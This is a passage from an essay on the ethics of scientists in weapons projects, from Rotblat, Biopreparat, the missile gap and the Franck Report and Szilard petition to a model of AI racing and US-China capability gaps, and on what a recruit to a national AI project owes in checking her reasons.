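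Rotblat's conduct suggests that anyone who joins a project for a particular reason must keep checking whether that reason still holds, and must act if it doesn't. To do this, a recruit has to know when she joins what her reason is and what evidence would count against it. She also has to find out who is likely to have that evidence, because her managers may have their own reasons for continuing and may not tell her when hers no longer applies.

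A scientist may be justified in staying even when her reason for joining has probably failed. Rotblat thought a German bomb unlikely for most of 1944, but he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. If Hitler had been the only leader with a bomb, the result would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it could justify staying. This is also the best answer to why he waited eight months after Groves's remark. He learned from the remark what Groves wanted, but it did not make a German bomb less likely. By December the chance of a German bomb had almost disappeared, but an Allied bomb might still do harm.

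She could act on the failure without resigning, by asking for different work or arguing for a change of aim. She could also stay for a new reason, provided she weighs it as carefully as if she were joining that day.

Checking the facts is not always enough, because the reasoning can be wrong from the start. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), Rotblat decided after the war that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, who would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. Rotblat could not have learned that from any intelligence report in 1939.

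A scientist whose private reasons for joining a project have lapsed is not obliged to stay until it ends, even if such departures make projects hard to run. Managers can reasonably ask for notice and a proper handover, and if her sudden exit would endanger others, she may have to stay until someone can replace her.

Rotblat's exit had little effect on anyone else, largely because he was forbidden to explain it. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning his real reason for leaving. He knew a fact that many of them needed to check their own reasons for working on the project. He had just talked his way out of an accusation of spying, so it is hard to blame him for keeping quiet, but the ban protected the project from its scientists' second thoughts.

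### Why the others stayed

In the 1985 essay, Rotblat listed his colleagues' reasons for staying. He could not discuss the matter once he had asked to leave, so the list comes from earlier conversations and from much later ones, when people had had time to improve their answers. Each reason might be a justification, meaning that staying was right, or only an excuse, meaning that staying was wrong but less blameworthy.

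The most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. An interest in physics cannot justify helping to build a weapon that could destroy a city. It is slightly better as an excuse, if people were too absorbed in the work to think about anything else. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. His admission is honest and the lapse is easy to understand, but conditional participation is supposed to prevent it.

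Some of the scientists driven by curiosity also held that they should debate the bomb's use only after the test. This made some sense, because governments would take a working bomb more seriously than a theoretical one. But the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, which left three weeks for the debate. The scientists could not have known the exact dates, but they knew they were assembling bombs as fast as possible.

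Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Their fear cannot justify continuing to build the bomb, but it is the strongest excuse on the list, because people are not usually morally required to ruin themselves, and the file on Rotblat suggests that such fears were reasonable. It is still only a partial excuse, because a physicist who dared not resign could have asked a trusted superior about Germany at much lower risk.

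Rotblat thought that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. They could have defended this on democratic grounds, since nobody had elected the physicists, but voters had no say either because the public did not know about the bomb. A government's right to decide how to use a weapon also does not oblige any particular person to make it.

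### The war with Japan

The remaining group Rotblat described stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. If they were right, the project had a new purpose just as the old one disappeared.

Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but the men in charge did not make the work conditional on that threat. Byers cites minutes from May 1943 in which the project's military policy committee already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". In March 1945 Groves recorded agreeing with a senior War Department official that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

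The war with Japan also called for a different argument. It was common knowledge in the project that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so there was nothing to deter. The bomb could have deterred Hitler without killing anyone, but using it to defeat Japan would probably mean dropping it on people. Someone could accept the case for deterrence without accepting the case for using the bomb against Japan, which raised new questions about likely targets and other ways to end the war.

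In December 1944, a scientist might have asked those questions and still decided to stay. The fighting in the Pacific was killing people daily, and she could not know how it would end. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before the invasion planned for November 1945, even without the bomb, but historians still argue about this, and nobody at Los Alamos could have read the survey when deciding whether to stay. Leaving was therefore not the only defensible choice, but the war with Japan cannot justify those who never asked the questions and learned what their work was for when they heard about Hiroshima.

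### Those who never joined

A few physicists refused from the beginning, including Lise Meitner and Max Born, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, was a refugee in Sweden when British colleagues invited her to join them in 1943, and she replied that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome and was then teaching in Quebec, turned down a place on the Allied atomic team in Montreal. He later left physics to study fossils and wild flowers.

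In 1943 the German threat still looked real, so they could not have refused on the grounds that it had passed. They had to hold the stronger view that such work was wrong, or wrong for them, even if Hitler might get the bomb first. The obvious objection is that if Germany had been close and every Allied physicist had felt as Meitner did, Hitler might have had the only bomb in the world. Rotblat never adopted their view. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently "should a similar situation arise".

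Refusing at the start does have one advantage over joining on a condition, because it doesn't depend on noticing later that the condition has failed. Many people came to Los Alamos because of Germany, but only Rotblat is known to have left because that reason had disappeared. A recruit who thinks she would be more like Feynman than like Rotblat has some reason to say no when she is first asked.

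## Scientists who armed against rivals weaker than believed

The scientists at Los Alamos overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project for about two years. American nuclear planners overestimated Soviet missile forces in the late 1950s, and Soviet germ-weapons scientists believed for about twenty years in an American programme that no longer existed. Few of them were foolish, and a recruit to a national AI project could make the same mistake about China.

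### Biopreparat and the missing American programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and the Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its managers told staff that the Americans were cheating too.

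Ken Alibek, an army doctor, became Biopreparat's first deputy director. Alibek (1999) told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Soviets assumed that the United States had continued its germ weapons programme despite the treaty. They had some reason to, since the Americans had made such weapons for more than two decades and Soviet officials knew from their own experience how easily ordinary laboratories could hide the work. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and intelligence analyst, has argued that American double agents also fed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme.

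In January 1991 American and British experts inspected four Biopreparat sites, and Alibek helped hide the sites' purpose from them. That December he joined the Soviet team that inspected American sites in return, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of US germ-weapons research. He found no weapons programme. He resigned within weeks and moved to the United States later in 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, had defected in October 1989 without such proof.

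Most of what outsiders know about Alibek's change of mind comes from Alibek. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, are warier of what he heard from others than of what he saw at Biopreparat. He claimed that the Red Army caused an outbreak of tularaemia, a bacterial disease, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942, but other researchers think the outbreak was natural. The cover of Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999) also calls him "the man who ran it", though he was second in command.

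His story about the American threat is convenient for him, because he is less to blame if his superiors deceived him. But even if he believed it, he knew his own side was breaking a treaty, because he was hiding the evidence from inspectors. Even a real American programme would have justified the Soviet one only if Moscow needed germ weapons to deter germ weapons, but it already had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack.

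### The missile gap

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and they wanted enough American weapons to deter a surprise attack.

In Truthdig's interview *Daniel Ellsberg*, Ellsberg recalled how widely estimates of the Soviet intercontinental missile force differed in 1961. In August, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, believed the Soviets had 1,000. The State Department estimated about 160 and the CIA about 120, while the Army and Navy thought there were only "a few". In September, new satellite pictures covered all the likely sites, and Ellsberg learned that the true number was four.

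Other records support his number, but not his account of how quickly everyone accepted it. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the official estimate fell in September 1961 from 140–200 Soviet missiles to 10–25, which was still too high. The American Prospect (1994) describes an estimate from later in 1961 of four missiles, all on low alert. A later intelligence estimate, which the U.S. State Department has published, also put deployment of the first Soviet model at four launchers in one place.

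Ellsberg thought that the discovery disproved the idea that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because they could have built many more missiles and hadn't. That goes a little too far, since their first missile was large and clumsy and they might have been waiting for a better one. But his doubts about their aims had some official support by March 1963, when American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match US missile numbers, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963).

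American plans changed much less than the estimates did. Garthoff took part in an official review of what the new figures meant. According to Ellsberg, the reviewers considered whether American forces were still adequate, but never whether they might be too large. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he could not really justify more than about 400 missiles, but he settled on 1,000 because he feared Congress would turn on him if he asked for fewer.

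### Why the same mistake recurs

Secrecy kept the correction from people who needed it. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues had Top Secret clearance, but the satellite programme was classified above that. He heard the new figure only because someone broke the rules, and he could not tell RAND without making his colleagues lose their access. They kept analysing a threat the government already knew was imaginary. A Biopreparat scientist had even less chance of finding out, since she could not visit Maryland and had no safe way to question her managers.

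Worst-case planning adds to the overestimate. A planner who doesn't know how many missiles the enemy has may choose a high number, reasoning that too many defences are better than too few. The next office then treats that number as the likely one and adds its own margin.

People who gain from alarm about a rival also supply much of the information about it. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the missile gap gave John F. Kennedy a theme for his 1958 Senate and 1960 presidential campaigns, as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recounts. The alarm also suited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted to look strong. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to Weapons and Warfare.

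A claim can still be true when the person making it benefits from it. Air Force officers thought the Army and Navy were keeping their estimates low to hold down the Air Force's budget, and some called this treason. The Army and Navy may well have had that motive, but their estimate was the closest to the truth. A recruit who hears about a threat from someone who benefits from it should therefore ask what the evidence is and whether anyone without the same interest has seen it.

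### When a smaller threat changes the answer

Let *p* be the chance that the rival wins if our project does not exist. The project is worth its danger only if

*p* × *f* × *H* > *r* × *D*

where *f* is the fraction of the rival's chance that the project removes, *H* is the harm of a rival victory, *r* is the extra chance of a catastrophe that racing creates, and *D* is the harm of that catastrophe.

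Suppose a rival victory would do 100 units of harm and the project would halve the chance of one. Suppose also that racing adds a 5 per cent chance that someone loses control of a superintelligent system, which would do 200 units of harm.

| Rival's chance of winning without the project | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm added by racing | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 15 better |
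| 10% | 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 5 worse |

With these numbers, the project stops being justified when *p* falls below 20 per cent. Below that, it would do more harm than good even if its engineers were just as careful and its aims just as decent.

The answer depends on the other numbers too. If losing control would be no worse than a rival victory, the two sides are equal at a *p* of 10 per cent. The project would be worthwhile at 10 per cent if its managers slowed down on learning that the rival was weaker than believed, so that racing added a danger of less than 2.5 per cent. McNamara's 1,000 missiles are a reason not to assume that they would. A recruit could ask her managers what evidence about the rival would lead them to slow down, and be suspicious if they can't think of any.

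### Whether it is safer not to know

The danger that racing adds also depends on what the competitors know about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

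Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The *e* stands for enmity. When it equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks.
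- If everyone knows everything, the leading team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place.

In all three cases a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. A leader who can see a competitor close behind gives up just enough safety to stay in front. A team that doesn't know even its own capability cannot tell whether reducing safety would win the race, and in this example the likely gain is too small to be worth the risk.

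Rotblat's example supports checking on one's rivals, and the result counts against doing so less than it seems to, because the model assumes that every team is racing and will continue whatever it learns. Alibek learned that he had no competitor, and a team without competitors has no reason to skimp on safety. Even in the model, a leading team that discovers its lead is at least *e* takes no risks. Information is therefore most dangerous when it reveals a close race between teams that will not stop. A recruit can also check the facts to decide whether to join, without giving her managers a new reason to hurry.

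Armstrong and colleagues found that less enmity always lowers the danger. They suggest building trust and merging projects, and note that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

### How far behind China is

China's AI companies are much closer to their American competitors than the Soviet missile force was to the American one in 1961. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had reached a level that an American model reached 93 days earlier. Raschka adds that companies may have stronger unreleased models.

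Other tests put the gap at four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July and found little change by December. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind, using a set of tests that included some that were not public, whereas the developer's figures implied a gap of about two months.

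Headlines have been less steady, and a researcher who relied on the latest one to decide whether to join a project would have changed her mind twice in five months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, when the company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

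The evidence shows that China is a capable competitor, so she can't dismiss it as an imaginary one. But none of these tests measures *p*, the chance that China would win *without* the American project. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate the capabilities China produces itself from those it gets from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

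*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Analysts also credit the companies' efficiency for their progress. If distillation matters a great deal, an American slowdown would slow China too, and an American project that advances the frontier also helps China advance. If efficiency matters more, China could overtake the United States if it slowed down.

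The Chinese government's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor China, argues that the country's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. These aims are ambitious, and a stronger industry also helps an army. But the government lets Chinese companies give their best models away, which it probably would not do if it were set on sole control of superintelligence, though it could still change course.

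It is also uncertain whether anyone could "win" in the sense the rival-threat argument requires. A RAND strategy paper of September 2026, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, treats as an open question whether a single country could gain a decisive lead. Two researchers could therefore agree about every test score and still disagree about whether *p* is nearer to 50 or 10 per cent. If the gap is about three months, the race model also gives them a reason to worry about safety at the American companies, which can see how close their competitors are.

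### The cost of underestimating a rival

Underestimating a rival can be just as dangerous, as the Soviet germ programme also shows. While Alibek's colleagues overestimated the Americans, Western governments underestimated Biopreparat and began to grasp its size only after Pasechnik defected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, about fifty Soviet centres worked on the programme, which produced germs that antibiotics could not kill. If Moscow had used them, American doctors would have been badly unprepared.

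A rival's weakness may also be temporary. The Soviet Union had four launchers in 1961, but American intelligence expected it to have between 205 and 235 in operation by mid-1964. Axios reported that American officials had taken comfort in China being six to twelve months behind in AI, until Kimi K3 appeared.

Those harms enter the calculation through *p*. They do not justify acting as though *p* were always high, because an unnecessary race does more than waste money. When the United States gave up germ weapons and the Soviet Union secretly built more, the United States lacked vaccines, treatments and good intelligence, and germ weapons of its own would not have filled that gap.

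Someone who is unsure how strong the rival is can look for work that would be useful either way. The engineers who built the reconnaissance satellites helped protect the United States from a surprise attack and also supplied the evidence that there was no missile gap. A computer scientist today could protect American models from theft, or develop ways to check what other countries are training. Both would help if China is racing and would add little danger if it isn't.

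### What is owed when the belief proves false

A scientist's blame for joining a project depends largely on whether her belief about the rival was reasonable at the time. Her blame for staying depends more on whether she checked that belief when she could. Her duties after learning the truth are a separate matter, because she may have helped build something dangerous even if her mistake was honest.

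Ellsberg's belief was fairly reasonable until 1961, since he had no access to the satellite pictures. He and his colleagues were less careful in dismissing the Army and Navy, whose officers had looked at the same scanty evidence. The Biopreparat staff's belief was also understandable, and most of them could not check it. But Alibek had a reason to doubt his work whatever the Americans were doing, because the treaty banned it.

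Leaving is the obvious response when scientists learn that a rival is weaker than they believed, and Alibek left. Ellsberg still had good reason to think that the United States needed some deterrent, so he could have stayed and argued for a smaller one.

She should also correct the record, especially if she helped to spread the mistake. Ellsberg could not do this openly in 1961 without revealing the satellite programme, but he could have pressed his superiors to clear more RAND analysts to see the evidence. He published his account decades after the missiles were put in their silos.

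Alibek gave the American government valuable information about what Biopreparat had made. In 1998 he also said that Russia was still secretly developing biological weapons, which Russian officials denied (RFE/RL, 1998). He may have been right, but he had left six years earlier. By then he was working for Battelle, a research contractor, and the Los Angeles Times later headlined its article about him "Selling the threat of bioterrorism". Someone whose past work rested on a false alarm ought to be especially careful not to raise another, and to say which of her claims she knows first-hand and up to what date.

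Repair is harder, since nobody can uninvent a weapon. Alibek said his goal in the United States was to help eliminate the danger of biological weapons. Thousands of his former colleagues lost their jobs or much of their work when the money ran out, and from the mid-1990s the United States paid for joint projects with their institutes to keep germs and expertise from spreading. An AI researcher might similarly help to secure or dismantle the system she built. She would owe more of this work if she had designed the system's most dangerous parts than if she had maintained its computers.

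## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why. Some scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had produced the first nuclear chain reaction, had similar doubts but stayed and tried to change what the government would do with the bomb. They had more time to think than the staff at Los Alamos because, as Byers notes, they had already solved most of the laboratory's main problems.

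In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Leo Szilard, chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, began to ask what the bomb was for. In *Reminiscences*, he described taking his worries to James Byrnes, whom President Truman was about to make secretary of state, and warning him that using the bomb might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Byrnes replied that, according to General Groves, Russia had no uranium. He added that a display of American power might make the Russians more manageable. Szilard had handed Byrnes a secret document, which infuriated the army. By Szilard's account, Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, tried to calm things down by appointing a committee to discuss whether and how to use the bomb.

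### The Franck committee's argument

James Franck, a German-born physicist with a Nobel Prize, chaired the committee. The other members were Szilard, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg and J. C. Stearns. Rabinowitch did most of the writing, and they finished on 11 June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued as follows:

1. The United States cannot keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Foreign physicists already know the basic science, and a country as large as the Soviet Union very probably has uranium.
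2. A bigger stockpile will not make Americans safe. A rival that fears being outgunned will be tempted to strike first, and much of American industry sits in a few crowded cities.
3. Safety therefore depends on an international agreement with inspections. The only alternative is to disperse the cities.
4. Every great power dreads nuclear war, so the obstacle to an agreement is mistrust.
5. If the United States drops the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries will not trust it when it proposes to ban such weapons, and an arms race will follow.
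6. It should therefore first reveal the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves.

After such a demonstration, the committee would have accepted using the bomb against Japan, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the allies and the American public approved.

Franck and colleagues then supposed that no international agreement was possible. In that case, they thought, the United States might do better to keep the bomb secret for now, because the race would begin once other countries knew that it worked, and every year of delay would lengthen the American lead. A surprise attack on Japan was therefore unwise whether or not one expected international control to succeed. Even an official who cared only about American power could accept the second argument.

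The Franck Report suggested controlling nuclear weapons either by rationing uranium ore, which would also rule out nuclear power, or by letting countries produce freely while inspectors accounted for every pound mined.

The committee's argument was weakest on the war itself. Its members doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. They admitted that a sudden attack might save American lives, but said only that the later harm "may" outweigh this. Knebel and Bailey report in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* that a week later General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, estimated 31,000 casualties in the first month of an invasion of Japan. The seven scientists in Chicago had no such figures to weigh against the arms race they predicted.

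### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. This was partly unfair, since the committee had mentioned American lives, though it had not tried to count them. Compton added that unless the United States used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. The committee's answer to this was the demonstration it had proposed.

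Compton also belonged to the Scientific Panel, with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The panel advised the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to consider the bomb. On 16 June the panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that fellow scientists disagreed with one another. The panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It did not explain why a demonstration would fail. It recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used.

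On 1 June, before Franck's committee had finished, the Interim Committee had advised the United States to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, but reduced the advice about telling allies to a suggestion that Truman mention a new weapon when he went to Berlin in July.

Franck's objection came late, but an earlier one had also failed. Knebel and Bailey found in the project's files that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's most senior scientific advisers, had urged Stimson in September 1944 to demonstrate the bomb before using it. Both men later sat on the Interim Committee that recommended an attack without warning.

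### Szilard's two drafts

By the start of July, Szilard believed he could not stop the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted the scientists to put their moral opposition on record. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, he asked Truman not to use the bomb at that stage of the war. Some colleagues told him they would sign something milder, so he wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July.

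| | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the president | No atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | No atomic bombs unless Japan has refused detailed, public surrender terms; even then, he should weigh the moral responsibilities |
| If Japan refuses to surrender | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The United States might find itself forced to use the bomb |
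| Attacks on cities | Calls the bomb a means of "ruthless annihilation" and likens American air raids to German raids on England | Leaves out both remarks |
| The American lead | Not mentioned | Brings an "obligation of restraint" |
| Chicago signatures | 59 | 70 (Szilard and 69 others) |

Szilard noticed that hardly any chemists signed the first draft. They told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would cost fewer lives than continuing the war without it. He dismissed this as a utilitarian argument he had heard too often in Germany. That was unfair to the chemists, who were asking a serious moral question, though he was right that killing a city's inhabitants might be wrong even if it shortened the war. About twenty signers of the final text worked in chemistry, so the new wording probably won some of them over. But the total number of signers rose by only eleven, so either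 some of the first signers dropped out or Szilard later exaggerated the chemists' absence.

The milder wording turned the first draft's ban, which the bombing of Hiroshima would plainly have broken, into a condition that the government could claim to have met. On 26 July the Allies published terms for Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. The signers could have objected that the terms did not mention the emperor's future or the atomic bomb, but they would have been arguing over how much detail was enough.

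Szilard sent the first draft to colleagues at other sites with *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945). He wrote that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's acts, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. Those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. The comparison assumes that using the bomb would be wrong, which the chemists disputed. For those who agreed with Szilard that it would be wrong, the comparison was a good answer to the objection that signing was pointless, because a small chance of success is a poor excuse for silence when speaking out carries little risk.

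The army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced material for the bomb, because it revealed that a usable weapon existed, but many people had already signed. Gest, who had signed as a young researcher, counted the signatures in the National Archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he reports about 152 across all versions, including at least 67 from Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge signers used a separate text, which called on the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction".

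Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked the physicist Edward Teller to do so, but Teller declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that scientists should not have a voice in how to use the bomb just because they had built it by accident of history. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller later said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that Teller had probably agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

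### Why Truman never saw the petition

Franck and several others insisted that the petition go to the president through official channels. Szilard feared that officials would file it until the war was over, but he gave way. (In the end, Szilard and Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who signed the final text.)

On 19 July Szilard handed the petition to Compton, asking that only the person authorised to open the president's mail should open it. Compton sent it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves the next day and recommended forwarding it to Truman. Groves kept it until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office, and Stimson's assistant put it in the secret files. Truman was about to sail home from Europe, and was still at sea when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

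In a May 1946 memorandum, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained why officials had not sent the petition on. He said that they had already settled whether to use the bomb, that the scientists had been free to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was abroad. The president's absence is a weak reason, since Groves had kept the papers for a week. The reason about the panel is stronger, because its members did report that some scientists wanted a demonstration. But the members disagreed with those scientists, and their two-page recommendation left out the Franck committee's estimates of how soon other countries would have bombs.

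A few dissenting statements apparently did reach Truman. Knebel and Bailey mention a letter from O. C. Brewster, who helped produce the bomb's material, and a protest from Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy. The statements did not change his mind. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, so the petition might well have failed even if he had read it.

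### What the Chicago scientists wanted

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory under him, to find out what the staff thought. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing about a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
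| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Give a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

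People have since cited the poll both for and against the bombing, because nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". The phrase could mean exploding the bomb over an empty stretch of coast, or destroying a naval base and everyone in it.

Nichols counted the second option as an attack, added it to the first and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan. *U.S. News & World Report* counted it as a demonstration in 1960, added it to the third option and got 72 per cent in favour of demonstrating the bomb first. Adding the fourth option gives 83 per cent, which is presumably the basis for Mitchell's claim in *The First Nuclear Protest* that over 80 per cent wanted a demonstration. If only a demonstration that attacked nothing counts, the figure is 37 per cent. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) points out that 87 per cent chose one of the first three options, all of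 which allowed for eventual military use.

The common claim that most of the scientists favoured a demonstration is true only if a demonstration could include an attack. Few voted for the most effective attack straight away, and even fewer voted to rule out military use altogether. Nearly three-quarters wanted Japan to have a chance to surrender after a first, limited explosion and before full use. Compton told Washington that he was with the majority, but it is hard to see how destroying Hiroshima could count as anything less than full use.

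### The duty to warn

Franck and colleagues did not claim a right to decide. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which everyone else was unaware, and said that this knowledge gave them a duty to speak. Their argument from special knowledge can be set out in four steps:

1. A few people know of a grave danger that the people exposed to it do not know about.
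2. Those who will decide cannot take the danger into account unless somebody who understands it tells them.
3. The few can tell them at a cost that is small compared with the danger.
4. So they must tell them.

An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge owes the city a warning even if she knows nothing about transport policy. The atomic scientists had a stronger duty to warn because their work was secret. The engineer might assume that a journalist or another engineer would find the crack, but in 1945 Congress and the public did not know that the bomb existed. A warning also leaves the decision with officials, so scientists who give one avoid the charge of defying democratic authority that those who refuse to work may face.

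Oppenheimer objected that scientists know too little about politics. He signed the Scientific Panel's recommendations, in which the four members disclaimed any "special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that the bomb had created. He was right that a physicist has no particular insight into whether Japan's leaders would surrender after watching an explosion in a desert. But Franck's committee had already said that it did not presume to speak with authority on policy. Scientists who lack political competence should be modest about their recommendations, but they are still obliged to report a danger.

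The panel also failed to follow its own principle that scientists were not competent to judge the bomb's use. By that principle, its members should have answered the technical questions and forwarded the Franck Report without a verdict, but they endorsed direct military use. It was proper for them to give an opinion because Stimson's committee had asked for one, but the request did not make them better qualified than Franck.

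Szilard sometimes claimed too much for scientists' judgment. In a March 1945 memorandum for President Roosevelt, he wrote that only scientists with first-hand knowledge could evaluate the situation the country would face in a few years. They could evaluate part of it, such as how long the American lead would last. Franck's committee thought that other countries might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Szilard recalled that Bush, Conant and Compton had expected it to take perhaps fifteen years. The committee was no more reliable than anyone else about the war. It doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, and Japan surrendered within days of the second, though the Soviet Union had also just invaded Manchuria.

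An AI researcher who has tested a system can likewise say with some authority how often it fails or how easily someone could steal it. She has less authority on how China would react if her government deployed it. She may still give her opinion on that as a citizen, but she should make clear which of her claims rest on her tests.

### What objecting achieved and what it cost

The objectors did not change how the United States used the bomb. They had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department tried to hurry a bill on the control of atomic energy through Congress after one day of hearings. Szilard gave the story to a newspaper and lobbied in Washington with the physicist Edward Condon, while scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge organised against the bill. The bill never reached the House floor. The scientists no longer depended on Groves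 to deliver their message, and blocking the bill was also easier than preventing the bombing, which had not required a vote in Congress.

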